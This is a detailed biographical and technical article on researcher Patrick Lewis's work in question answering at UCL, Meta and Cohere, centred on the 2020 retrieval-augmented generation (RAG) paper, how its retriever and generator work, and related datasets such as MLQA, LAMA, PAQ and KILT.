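# Patrick Lewis: research career at University College London, Meta and Cohere

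## Who is Patrick Lewis, and how did he come to work on question answering?

Patrick Lewis is a machine-learning researcher in London who studies how language models can answer questions from written sources. He is the first author of *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which gave retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) its name. In a RAG system, a language model looks up passages of text and then writes its answer from them. Lewis did that work as a doctoral student at University College London (UCL) and Facebook AI Research (FAIR), which later became part of Meta AI. In 2022 he joined Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses.

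- Around 2015: tries out language models while studying chemistry, according to TIME's *Patrick Lewis* (2024), a short profile in the magazine's list of influential people in AI.
- 2018: publishes his first papers, one on similarities between diseases and one on machines that read rules, and begins his doctorate at about the same time.
- 2019: publishes three papers on question answering and on the facts inside language models.
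- 2020: publishes the RAG paper.
- 2021 or 2022: finishes the doctorate and works as a research scientist at Meta AI in London.
- 2022: moves to Cohere, where TIME gave his post in 2024 as director of machine learning.

Anyone who looks up Patrick Lewis's papers will also find work by other people named Lewis. One is Mike Lewis, a co-author of the RAG paper, who is a research scientist in Seattle with a doctorate from Edinburgh, according to Facebook AI's *Mike Lewis*. The bibliography database dblp splits Patrick Lewis's work between two records. *Patrick S. H. Lewis* covers his work at UCL and Facebook, while "Patrick Lewis 0002" carries the Cohere affiliation, so counting the papers in only one record misses some of them.

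### The ideas behind the work

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, so it can also write text. It usually reads from left to right and estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. Multiplying those estimates gives the probability of a whole text: p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}). BERT, the model in most of the experiments below, instead learned to fill in words hidden at random positions in books and English Wikipedia, using the text on both sides of each gap. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) give the example of a sentence about Dante's birth in 1265 with the birthplace blanked out.

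To fill that gap reliably, the network has to store something about Dante in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Knowledge stored in the weights is called parametric memory. The model can use it without looking anything up, but people can't easily correct a single fact in it, and answers drawn from it come without a source. Non-parametric memory is text stored outside the weights, which the model can search and people can replace without retraining the model. In the RAG paper, this is an index of Wikipedia.

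A model usually produces a fluent answer even when the relevant fact is not in its weights. Researchers call a model's fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or if the model's sources do not support it.

In extractive question answering, the system receives a passage that contains the answer and marks the answer in it. Open-domain question answering is harder because the system receives no passage, so it must rely on its weights or find the text itself. To find text, it uses a retriever, a component that picks the passages most relevant to a question from a large collection. DrQA, a popular system of this type that Danqi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017, ranked Wikipedia articles by the words they shared with the question, then used a neural network to extract an answer from the top few.

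Lewis's early papers are easiest to follow with an eye on one detail, namely where the passage comes from.

### From chemistry to machine reading

Lewis first played with language models while studying chemistry. He told TIME that his dream of computers that help people understand and use knowledge goes back to that time, and in 2024 he said he was "still kind of chasing that".

One of his first two papers is close to chemistry. *Understanding and predicting disease relationships through similarity fusion* (Oerton, Roberts and colleagues, 2018), on which Lewis was the third of five authors, maps the relationships between 84 diseases. The team scored how similar each pair was on six kinds of data, including gene expression, shared drugs and co-occurrence in the medical literature. They then adjusted the scores so that no single kind dominated, and averaged them. About 15% of the resulting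 links were between diseases in different standard categories, such as psoriasis and inflammatory bowel disease, and 62% were between diseases that share a drug. The team came from Cambridge's chemistry department and from Healx, a company that uses AI to develop treatments for rare diseases and is led by another of the five, Tim Guilliams, according to Founders at the University of Cambridge. Either affiliation would be consistent with Lewis moving from chemistry towards work with data.

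The other paper, *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018), lists Lewis as one of three equal first authors and gives his affiliation as Bloomsbury AI, a London start-up. It is about reading official rules, which rarely contain the literal answer to a person's question. For example, someone working for an employer in Canada asks whether to keep paying UK National Insurance. The rule covers only the first 52 weeks abroad, so a competent assistant has to ask how long the person has been away before answering.

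To build a test of this, Saeidi and colleagues took 948 snippets of real rules and had annotators write an initial question for each, followed by the questions an assistant would need to ask. A program answered yes or no at random, and further annotators filled in the branches it had not taken, until each snippet had a complete tree of possible conversations. Other annotators wrote short personal scenarios to accompany them. The resulting dataset, ShARC, has 32,436 items. Humans chose correctly between yes, no and a further question 93.9% of the time. A standard neural model did poorly despite nearly 22,000 training items. Hand-written heuristics were better at choosing the next question but still made mistakes interpreting the scenarios. The designers assumed throughout that somebody had already found the right snippet.

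### A doctorate split between UCL and Facebook

Guillaume Bouchard, Luis Ulloa and Sebastian Riedel founded Bloomsbury AI in 2015, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook acquires UK AI and natural language startup* (2018). The company grew out of UCL, where Riedel taught. Its product, Cape, answered questions using websites and documents. Global University Venturing reported that Facebook was expected to pay between $23 million and $30 million for the company. The staff were to work from FAIR's London office, according to First Capital's *Bloomsbury AI joins Facebook*. ITPro's *Facebook boosts smart tech with Bloomsbury AI buy* quotes a statement in which Facebook praised the team's skill in reading unstructured documents "in order to answer any question".

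Riedel, a co-author of the ShARC paper, became one of Lewis's two doctoral supervisors, alongside Pontus Stenetorp, who leads UCL's natural language processing group. Lewis's author biography for *PAQ* (2021), a later paper on question answering, describes him as a student dividing his time between the university and FAIR. He was in his third year in February 2021, according to Facebook AI's *FAIR unveils U.K. PhD program in partnership with UCL* (2021), so he started around 2018, close to the Bloomsbury deal. The dates and affiliations suggest but do not confirm that Lewis followed Riedel from the start-up into FAIR.

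The February 2021 announcement made such arrangements a formal programme, with four UCL students in its first year. In a testimonial, Lewis, who was already there, said he valued the computing cluster, the feedback from senior researchers and the "bottom-up" choice of projects. He also said the continuity let students build long research plans, which a summer internship does not.

The new programme also drew criticism. In the *New Statesman* article *How UCL's groundbreaking AI research became entangled in Facebook's net*, Williams (2021) reported that Facebook had bought three start-ups close to UCL's computer science department and jointly employed four professors. Critics feared that doctoral students on Facebook's payroll might have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Riedel replied that students had full freedom, that Facebook did not set their directions and that they published their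 work openly. Neither Facebook nor UCL directly answered Williams's questions about non-disclosure. The dispute concerned the new programme rather than Lewis's own terms, but his 2019 papers fit Riedel's account of publication, since each came with public code or data, or a promise to release it. The papers don't show how freely he chose his topics.

According to Underline's undated speaker biography, *Patrick Lewis*, Lewis was at Meta AI and had recently completed his doctorate. The biography describes his field as "knowledge-intensive" language processing, meaning tasks for which an average person would need a search engine or a library. He was interested in models that access knowledge precisely and attribute it, and whose knowledge people can update and control.

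### Training without labelled questions

By 2019 the best systems were beating humans on SQuAD, a standard set of more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. But these systems needed all those labelled questions for training. In *Unsupervised Question Answering by Cloze Translation*, Lewis, Denoyer and Riedel (2019) asked how well a system could answer questions without being trained on any labelled ones.

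Their answer was to manufacture the questions, working backwards from the text. The program draws a paragraph c from Wikipedia, then an answer a inside it, usually a name or a date, and finally a question q that fits both:

p(q, a, c) = p(c) · p(a | c) · p(q | a, c)

The last factor is hard because blanking out the answer gives a fill-in-the-gap statement, or cloze, rather than a natural question. For a cloze about the year in which the Paris Sevens became the last stop on the rugby calendar, a real person would ask "when". To turn clozes into questions, the three authors borrowed a method for translating between languages without paired sentences. They collected five million clozes and five million genuine questions from the web, with no cloze matched to a question. The translator learned each style by repairing corrupted sentences, and learned to convert between them by translating sentences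 into the other style and back. The three then trained an ordinary question-answering model on the output as if people had written it.

On SQuAD, the best version reached an F1 score of 56.4. F1 measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers, up to 100. BERT-large scored 90.9 with the full labelled set, and an early supervised system from 2016 scored 51.0. The method also helped when few labels were available, raising F1 from 40.0 to 59.3 with 32 labelled examples.

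A cruder variant, which dropped and shuffled words in the cloze and put a question word in front, scored on average within 1.8 points of the learned translator. So a good part of the score probably reflects SQuAD itself, where a system can often find the answer by looking near the question's words in the passage. The method was "unsupervised" in the sense that it used no labelled questions and answers, but the tools that picked out names and clauses had been trained on other labelled data. Lewis later returned to the idea of mass-producing questions with *PAQ*, which has 65 million of them.

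### Seven languages

Labelled questions were even scarcer in languages other than English, and researchers often could not measure how well their systems worked in those languages. Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues (2019) built *MLQA*, a question-answering test in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi, Vietnamese and Simplified Chinese.

Lewis and his colleagues wanted the same question in several languages without translating whole documents, which is expensive and produces stilted text. So they searched Wikipedia articles on the same topic for sentences with the same meaning in four languages. Crowd workers wrote English questions whose answers were in the shared sentence. Professional translators then translated the questions and marked the answers in the other languages' articles. The set has 12,738 questions in English and between 5,029 and 6,006 in each of the other languages. As the team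 acknowledged, volunteers often translate Wikipedia articles from English, so the articles are less independent than they look.

The systems were trained only on English questions. XLM, a multilingual model, did best overall, scoring 74.9 F1 in English, 68.0 in Spanish, 62.2 in German, 61.4 in Vietnamese, 61.1 in Chinese, 54.8 in Arabic and 48.8 in Hindi. Another model did better in Hindi, scoring 55.0, when its training questions were translated by machine. Lewis and colleagues checked XLM's inexact answers by hand. Only 39% were completely wrong, while 49% overlapped with the correct words, so the stricter exact-match scores understate the models' performance.

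Because the questions were parallel, the team could also pair a question in one language with a passage in another, which lowered XLM's score by a further 8.2 points on average. This paper has the least to do with retrieval of the three from 2019, since the system always receives the passage. Lewis wrote it with Barlas Oğuz, who was also his co-author on later work about retrievers.

### What the weights hold

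Petroni, Lewis and five co-authors tested language models without giving them a passage to read. They wanted to know how many facts a model had learned from ordinary training, and whether it could replace a knowledge base, a database of facts in the form (Dante, born-in, Florence).

Their test, LAMA, turns each fact into a sentence with one word missing. By their definition, a model "knows" the fact if it can fill in the word. They wrote one template per relation by hand and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words. The scores below are the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the right word first.

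| Source of facts | Facts | BERT-large | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE: births and deaths | 5,527 | 10.5 | 7.6 (relation extraction) |
| T-REx: 41 relations from Wikidata | 34,039 | 32.3 | 33.8 (relation extraction) |
| ConceptNet: common sense | 11,458 | 19.2 | none |
| SQuAD questions rewritten as gaps | 305 | 17.4 | 37.5 (DrQA) |

The relation-extraction system was given sentences known to state the facts, along with generous help in matching names. The paper's surprising result was that BERT roughly equalled it without such preparation. But always guessing the most common answers for each relation would score 22.0 on T-REx, so BERT beat guesswork there by only about ten points. Its results also varied widely by type of fact, from 74.5 for one-to-one relations such as capital cities to 1.4 for dates of birth.

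The comparison with DrQA is the most relevant to Lewis's next work. DrQA, which used a retriever, gave a correct first answer more than twice as often as BERT-large. Petroni and colleagues stressed how close the two were when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten counted, at 57.1 for BERT-large and 63.5 for DrQA, but someone who asks a question generally wants one answer.

BERT's mistakes were also hard to spot because it usually predicted a word of the right type, such as IBM instead of Oracle as the developer of a piece of software, or EMI instead of Capitol as Joe Cocker's record label. These were single-word hallucinations. The team warned that even the correct answers might have come from words that often appear together in the training text rather than from anything like understanding.

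The scores are a lower bound, since a model may fail on one phrasing and succeed on another. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes how other researchers raised BERT's results considerably by varying the prompts. Restricting answers to single words also left out many facts. Others took up the question, and *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) credits the 2019 paper with introducing the idea of language models as knowledge bases.

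In May 2020 much of the same team repeated the LAMA test in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), this time using an off-the-shelf search system to supply the model with text. Neither the model nor the search system received extra training. Relevant passages raised BERT's scores significantly. For the RAG paper, released the same month, Lewis and his co-authors trained a retriever and a generator jointly.

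## What was his part in retrieval-augmented generation, and how did it work?

Lewis was the first of the RAG paper's twelve authors. The last was Douwe Kiela, then also a researcher at Facebook AI Research. Both have described how the project began, but their accounts start with different events.

### Two accounts of the start

Merritt (2023) interviewed Lewis for the blog of the chip company NVIDIA in *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation, aka RAG?*. In this account, the London team was trying to pack more knowledge into a language model's weights, and measured its progress with a benchmark it had built, probably LAMA, the gap-filling test from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. A Google paper then helped inspire the idea of "a trained system that had a retrieval index in the middle of it", which could learn to write any kind of text. Lewis plugged a promising retriever from another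 Meta team into the work in progress, and the first results were so good that his supervisor told him to "take the win", since such set-ups rarely work the first time.

Kiela came to the project from grounding, the subject of his doctoral thesis. The term now usually means tying a model's statements to identifiable sources, but then it meant linking words to something outside language, such as what a cat looks like. In Madrona's *RAG Inventor Talks Agents, Grounded AI, and Enterprise Impact*, a podcast interview that seems to date from 2025, Kiela recalled discussing with a doctoral student, Ethan Perez, whether they could ground language in other text instead of images. Wikipedia was the obvious choice. They then found that Riedel and Lewis already had "amazing first models" for open-domain question answering, and the two groups began working together. Kiela also said they were lucky that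 FAISS, Facebook's fast vector-search library, already existed.

These accounts are compatible. Each man begins with his own group and credits the other's, and Lewis told Merritt that Perez and Kiela made major contributions. Only Kiela mentions the London group's earlier work on question answering, and only Lewis describes connecting the new retriever.

Neither man is proud of the name. Lewis said the team had always planned to find a nicer one, but when the time came to write the paper, "no one had a better idea". Kiela said the authors still joke about it.

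### Finding the passages

The 2020 model pairs a retriever, which finds passages, with a generator, a language model that uses them to write the answer. The retriever searches the model's non-parametric memory, a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia. The team split the articles into about 21 million passages of 100 words each.

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues built the retriever, DPR, in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). Lewis was also a co-author, though apparently not from the start. The RAG paper's reference list gives seven authors for the DPR paper, without him, and a later version of the DPR paper lists him fourth of eight. This fits his description of DPR as another team's system.

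Older retrievers such as BM25 rank passages by the words they share with the question, so they struggle when the wording differs. For example, a question might ask about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the useful passage says "villain". DPR is a form of dense retrieval, which compares vectors instead. One BERT network turns the question into a vector of 768 numbers, and a second does the same for each passage. DPR scores each passage by the inner product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results, and picks the passages with the highest scores. A passage's vector does not depend on the question, so the team could compute all 21 million in advance and store them in a FAISS index.

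Karpukhin and colleagues trained the two networks on questions paired with passages that contain the answer. They took 128 questions at a time and raised the score of each question's own passage relative to the other questions' passages. They also added a harder wrong passage for each question, one that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer.

On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, DPR's top 20 passages included the answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25. DPR beat BM25 even when trained on just 1,000 examples. BM25 did better on only one of the five datasets, SQuAD, probably in part because SQuAD's question writers had the passage in front of them and reused its words.

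RAG turns DPR's scores into weights. If x is the question, z is a passage, and q(x) and d(z) are their vectors, then:

p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z)ᵀ q(x))

During training the model keeps the five or ten passages with the highest weights.

### Writing the answer

The generator is BART-large, a language model with 400 million weights that was trained to write by repairing corrupted text. It takes the question joined to one passage and gives a probability for each possible next word. Each passage produces its own set of probabilities, and Lewis and his co-authors tried two ways of combining them.

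RAG-Sequence treats one passage as the source of the whole answer. It computes the probability of the full answer under each passage, then takes the weighted sum:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y₁, …, y_{i−1})

RAG-Token takes the weighted sum separately at every word:

p(y|x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z|x) p(y_i | x, z, y₁, …, y_{i−1})

Here y is the answer, y_i is its i-th token (a word or part of a word), and z ranges over the retrieved passages.

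Suppose the retriever finds two passages and the answer has two words:

| | Weight of passage | Probability of first word | Probability of second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Passage 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

RAG-Sequence gives (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.054 + 0.072 = 0.126.

RAG-Token gives (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.62 × 0.42 ≈ 0.26.

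Neither passage supports both words well. RAG-Token can draw the first word mainly from passage 1 and the second mainly from passage 2, so it assigns the answer about twice the probability.

The same thing happened in a real example from the paper, when the team asked RAG-Token to write a clue in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* whose answer was "Hemingway". One retrieved passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*. As the model began each title, the weight shifted to the passage that mentioned it. After the first word of the title, the weights evened out again, apparently because BART could complete the title from parametric memory. To check this, the team gave BART the words "The Sun" without any passage, and it completed the title.

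### Learning which passages help

Joint training adjusted the retriever and generator to make the correct answer more probable, by minimising −log p(y|x). It used questions and their correct answers, with no labels showing which passage was the right one.

It is not obvious why this should improve the retriever. The mathematics is in Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, who had built a system at Google with the same kind of weighted sum. Each training step changes a passage's score in proportion to:

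r(z) = [p(y|z,x) / p(y|x) − 1] · p(z|x)

Training therefore raises a passage's score if the correct answer is more probable with that passage than on average, and lowers it if the answer is less probable. In the example above, RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.09 under passage 1 and 0.18 under passage 2, with a weighted average of 0.126. If the answer is correct, r is about −0.17 for passage 1 and +0.17 for passage 2, so training shifts weight towards passage 2.

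Only this stage of training was done without labels, because DPR had already learned from questions paired with passages in two of the datasets that the team later used for testing. The training was only partly joint. Lewis and his co-authors updated BART and the network that encodes questions, but not the one that encodes passages, since changing it would have meant recomputing the index. By contrast, Guu and colleagues rebuilt their index every several hundred steps during REALM's initial training.

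### What the 2020 tests found

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* tested the method mainly on open-domain question answering, scoring it by the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer. The scores were competitive with or better than those of the best systems of 2020, but they don't indicate what current models can do.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | CuratedTREC |
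|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B with extra training on names and dates | 36.6 | – | 44.7 | – |
| REALM | 40.4 | – | 40.7 | 46.8 |
| DPR with an extractive reader | 41.5 | 57.9 | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| RAG-Token | 44.1 | 55.2 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 56.8 | 45.2 | 52.2 |

T5-11B answers from parametric memory alone. It has 11 billion weights, many times more than BART, yet RAG-Sequence beat it by almost eight points on Natural Questions and by less than a point on WebQuestions. On TriviaQA, RAG narrowly lost to DPR's extractive reader on the standard test set, but beat T5-11B by 68.0 to 60.5 on the test set available for T5.

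I find the comparison with DPR's reader the most informative because both systems began with the same retriever. Unlike an extractive reader, RAG could also use passages that only hinted at the answer. On Natural Questions, it answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

To test longer writing, the team asked raters to compare 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!* clues, each with one clue by BART alone and one by RAG-Token. The raters judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and BART's in 7.1%. They rated both good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and reached no majority on the rest. In one clue, BART mistakenly divided *The Divine Comedy* into "the Inferno, the Purgatorio & the Purgatorio". Retrieval reduced hallucination here but did not eliminate it, since some pairs had two poor clues.

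To measure the effect of joint training, the team also froze the retriever so that only BART learned. RAG-Sequence's score on the Natural Questions development set fell from 44.0 to 41.2. With BM25 keyword search in place of DPR, it was 31.8. Most of the improvement over keyword search therefore came from DPR as it was before joint training, which added a smaller amount. On FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, BM25 scored slightly higher than the trained retriever, 75.1 to 74.5. The team suggested that this was because FEVER's claims are full of names, which suit word matching.

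Finally, they tested the same trained model with Wikipedia indexes from 2016 and 2018. They asked it who held each of 82 positions, such as president of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The model was mostly relying on the text it retrieved, so people could update its answers by replacing the index, without retraining it. However, the test covered only one narrow type of question, and the model got about three in ten wrong even with the right index.

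In September 2020 the team released the code through Hugging Face, a popular library of language models. Lewis and his co-writers said in a Meta AI blog post, *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2020), that developers could use RAG with five lines of code.

### Who gets the credit?

Press and conference sources describe Lewis's and Kiela's roles differently. Merritt calls Lewis the lead author, and the show notes for MLST's podcast episode *Patrick Lewis (Cohere)* (2024) credit him with coining the term. TIME calls him a co-author of the paper that introduced RAG. The title of Madrona's interview with Kiela calls him the "RAG Inventor", whereas AI Engineer's conference biography, *Douwe Kiela*, calls him a co-author.

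NVIDIA has published both versions on its blog. One article gives Lewis's account, but another, *From RAG to Richness*, attributes the paper to "Kiela and his team". It also credits Kiela and Amanpreet Singh, who together founded the company Contextual AI, with first describing the architecture in 2020. Singh is not among the paper's twelve authors.

"Inventor" is too strong a word for either man. REALM appeared in February 2020, three months before the RAG paper, and already had a trained dense retriever and a sum over retrieved passages. But it answered questions by copying spans from a passage, and it needed its own compute-intensive initial training. Earlier dialogue systems, which Lewis and his co-authors cite, had already generated text from passages found by keyword-based retrieval. Lewis has placed RAG in a longer line of systems that includes Ask Jeeves and IBM's Watson, according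 to the show notes for Weaviate Podcast's *Patrick Lewis on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023).

The paper's contribution was to join a trained dense retriever to a general-purpose generator, tune them together, and show that the same method worked on several kinds of task. Kiela similarly claims that they were the first to get a vector database and a generative model working together. He calls REALM "an amazing paper" and thinks the name RAG lasted because the field was moving towards generative AI.

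In machine learning, a paper's first author has usually done the largest share of the work, and the last author has often supervised it. Lewis's account of connecting the retriever fits his place as first author, but it is his own recollection. He also says the group chose the name together.

### What people call RAG now

The term soon came to cover more than the 2020 model. By 2023 it applied to hundreds of papers and dozens of commercial services, according to Merritt. Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*. NVIDIA's *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)?* describes a common design that combines vector search with keyword search, often uses another model to re-rank the results, and then gives the best passages to a language model along with the user's request.

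Many of these systems involve no joint training. Kiela says this is because the strongest language models are available only through their owners' interfaces, so customers cannot adjust the weights. He argues that training the parts together still works better, and cites the 2020 paper's frozen comparison as evidence. But only the retriever was frozen in that comparison, while BART was still trained, so it does not show how well the system would have done with both parts frozen. Contextual AI continued to tune both parts together, under the name "RAG 2.0".

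The other big change is that language models can now decide when to search. The 2020 model retrieved passages for every input, using the input as the query, which Kiela calls passive retrieval. In active retrieval, an agent, meaning a language model that chooses its own next steps, decides whether to search, where to look and whether to try again. It can answer "Hi, how are you?" without searching, and if its first search fails, it can look somewhere else.

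In the Madrona interview, Kiela recommended using both long context windows and retrieval, the first for jobs such as summarising a document and the second for specific questions over a large collection. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and some people argue that a big enough window makes retrieval unnecessary because a user can put in every document. Kiela disagreed partly because of cost, since a model would have to read a whole *Harry Potter* book again for each question about it. He also pointed out that some collections are too big for any window.

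Kiela had a commercial interest in this answer because he was running a company that sells RAG systems. According to AI Engineer, he was still its chief executive when it introduced a tool called Agent Composer in January 2026. His remark that long context "doesn't really work yet" was about the models of the time and may well be out of date. The point about size is harder to dismiss, because the 2020 Wikipedia index alone holds about 2.1 billion words, and a window of a million words would hold less than 0.05% of it.

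## What else did he find at UCL and Meta?

Between August 2020 and August 2022, Lewis and a fairly stable group of co-authors published seven more papers on how language models find and use facts. Sebastian Riedel, his supervisor, co-wrote all seven, and Fabio Petroni, first author of the 2019 paper on the facts inside language models, co-wrote four. Aleksandra Piktus and Wen-tau Yih, who had worked on the RAG paper, also contributed, and Gautier Izacard, who worked at Meta and at the École normale supérieure in Paris, joined for the last two. The scores below are from the systems of those years, and current models are far more capable.

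### Test questions that were already in the training data

RAG and its rivals were tested on the Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions datasets. Each dataset had been split at random into training and test questions, and no question appeared word for word in both. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked how many test questions were slightly reworded training questions.

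The team could easily count repeated answers with a program, which showed that between 58% and 72% of the test answers also occurred in the training part. Finding repeated questions took human judgement. For 1,000 test questions from each set, the team pulled out up to 50 training questions with similar answers, and three expert annotators marked any that meant the same thing. They found a match for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. In a sample of 100 matched pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, one test question is "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and its training match has "does" in place of "plays".

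The team then obtained the test answers of several published systems and scored them separately on repeated and new questions. The best was Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), by Izacard and Edouard Grave, which encodes up to 100 retrieved passages one by one and writes its answer from all of them together. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Question in training data | Only the answer in training data | Neither |
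|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR with an extractive reader | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B, no retrieval | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, no retrieval | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying from the nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The system in the last row finds the training question most similar to the new one and repeats its answer. It slightly outscored BART, even though it can only give answers that appear in the training data. BART had apparently learned little more than the training questions.

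Lewis's own system, RAG, scored 44.5 overall but only 24.8 on fully new questions. The result still strengthened the case for retrieval, because RAG's lead over T5-11B grew from 8 points overall to 15 on those questions. Some of the drop may be because fully new questions are probably harder anyway, since their answers are rarely common ones such as countries and famous people.

A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), uses the study as its example of a contaminated test set. It says that many models scored zero on questions without overlap, but in the study only the systems that copied training answers scored zero. Contamination remains a problem. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, had lost its value, partly because models had been trained on some of its problems.

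### What makes a new question hard

Lewis was second of four authors on a follow-up, *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which examined why systems failed on new questions. The researchers broke each question into its question word, its verb, the people or things it named and whatever was left. They then sorted the test questions into three groups, and four expert annotators checked the result. The first group repeated training questions, the second named a person or thing that never appeared in training, and the third combined parts that had all appeared in training but never all in the same question.

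On Natural Questions, RAG scored 75.8 on repeats, 37.7 on new names and 30.4 on new combinations. T5-11B, which had no passages to read, scored 81.5, 12.6 and 17.5. It makes sense that RAG did better on new names, since a retriever can look them up. To test whether unfamiliar names were what made questions hard, the team took 100 questions containing them and substituted familiar names in both the questions and the passages. FiD gave the same answer in 73% of cases, so the unfamiliar name was probably not the main obstacle.

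The systems failed on new combinations for more than one reason. The retriever's top 20 passages contained the answer for about 75% of the questions in both new groups, compared with 89.5% of the repeats. Even when the passages contained the answer, the systems often picked the wrong detail, especially on much-discussed subjects with many similar passages. For example, when asked how many farmers there are in the USA, the model answered 2.2 million, which was the number of farms, although the passages gave the number of farmers as 3.2 million.

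### Preparing 65 million answers in advance

The copying system from the overlap study was weak because it had fewer than 80,000 questions to copy from, but it was small and fast, and its answers were easy to inspect. In early 2021 Lewis (first author) and seven co-authors, including Stenetorp, Liu, Piktus and Riedel, tried the same approach with far more questions. Their collection, PAQ (short for "probably asked questions"), holds 65 million questions with answers, all machine-written from Wikipedia.

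1. A model ranks Wikipedia's 21 million passages by how likely people are to ask about them, and the top 10 million go forward.
2. Other models pick out likely answers in each passage, such as names and dates.
3. BART writes questions to fit each answer.
4. FiD tries to answer each question by searching all of Wikipedia, without knowing which passage it came from. The question stays in the collection only if FiD arrives at the original answer.

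The last step removed more than three quarters of the 279 million questions. Earlier projects had checked each question against its own passage, which lets through questions that make sense only next to that passage. In one comparison, the stricter filter kept fewer than half as many questions as the older check, but accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 28.3% to 38.6%. The team inspected 50 questions and judged 82% accurate. In one faulty pair, the question was how many jerseys a basketball player had, and the answer was 2, the number on his shirt.

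RePAQ, the system that uses the collection, turns a new question into a vector, finds the stored question with the closest vector and returns its answer. An optional second model compares the best 50 matches more carefully. The team had no labelled pairs of equivalent questions for training, so they adapted the method from the RAG paper, using stored questions and answers where RAG used passages. For example, one question asked when anyone was last on the Moon, and the correct answer was "December 1972". A stored question with the answer "1972" received credit in training because it helped BART write the full date.

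With the second model, RePAQ scored 47.7% on Natural Questions, three points above RAG and almost four below FiD. On TriviaQA its best score was 52.1%, below RAG's 56.8%. Without the second model, RePAQ scored about 41% on Natural Questions but answered more than 1,000 questions a second on a machine with one graphics processor. FiD answered one every two seconds. Compressed versions of RePAQ, at 336 and 29 megabytes, won two of the four tracks in a 2020 contest for efficient question answering.

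The closeness of the match was also a good guide to whether the answer was right. Lewis and his co-authors therefore let RePAQ answer when it had a close match and passed the other questions to FiD. On Natural Questions, RePAQ answered 57% of the questions. The combination was twice as fast as FiD alone and about a point more accurate, at 52.3%. On TriviaQA, it was slightly less accurate than FiD alone.

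Lewis also ran his own overlap test on RePAQ. It scored 26.0% on questions where neither the question nor the answer appeared in the training data, about the same as RAG. This suggests the stored questions covered a fair amount beyond the training data, though for 32% of test questions none of the 50 closest matches had the right answer. Putting the pairs in parametric memory worked much less well than searching them. BART trained on the same 65 million pairs, without being able to look them up, scored only 32.7% overall.

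Others built on the collection. *QA Is the New KR* (2022) describes QAMAT, a later system that beat RePAQ and could also answer questions that need several facts. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023) introduces a similar database, drawn from all 21 million passages to cover less popular subjects.

### Comparing systems and shrinking them

Systems were hard to compare across tasks in 2020 because each dataset had its own format and often its own copy of Wikipedia. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) converted 11 datasets to one format and one Wikipedia snapshot from August 2019. Lewis was fourth of 13 authors. The datasets cover five tasks: answering questions, checking claims, holding a conversation, matching names to Wikipedia pages and filling in missing facts about a person or thing.

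KILT also scores grounding, giving a system credit for a correct answer only if it ranks the right Wikipedia page or pages at the top of its results. Under this rule, RAG's score fell from 44.4 to 32.7 on Natural Questions, from 71.3 to 38.1 on TriviaQA, and from 27.0 to 3.2 on HotpotQA, where each question needs two pages.

The rule can be too harsh, because Wikipedia repeats information across pages and an unlisted page may support the answer equally well. The team paid crowd workers to find more such pages, which raised the average number listed per question in Natural Questions from 1 to 1.57. The rule can also be too lenient, because a correct page doesn't prove that the model used it. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that a separate program could supply the page.

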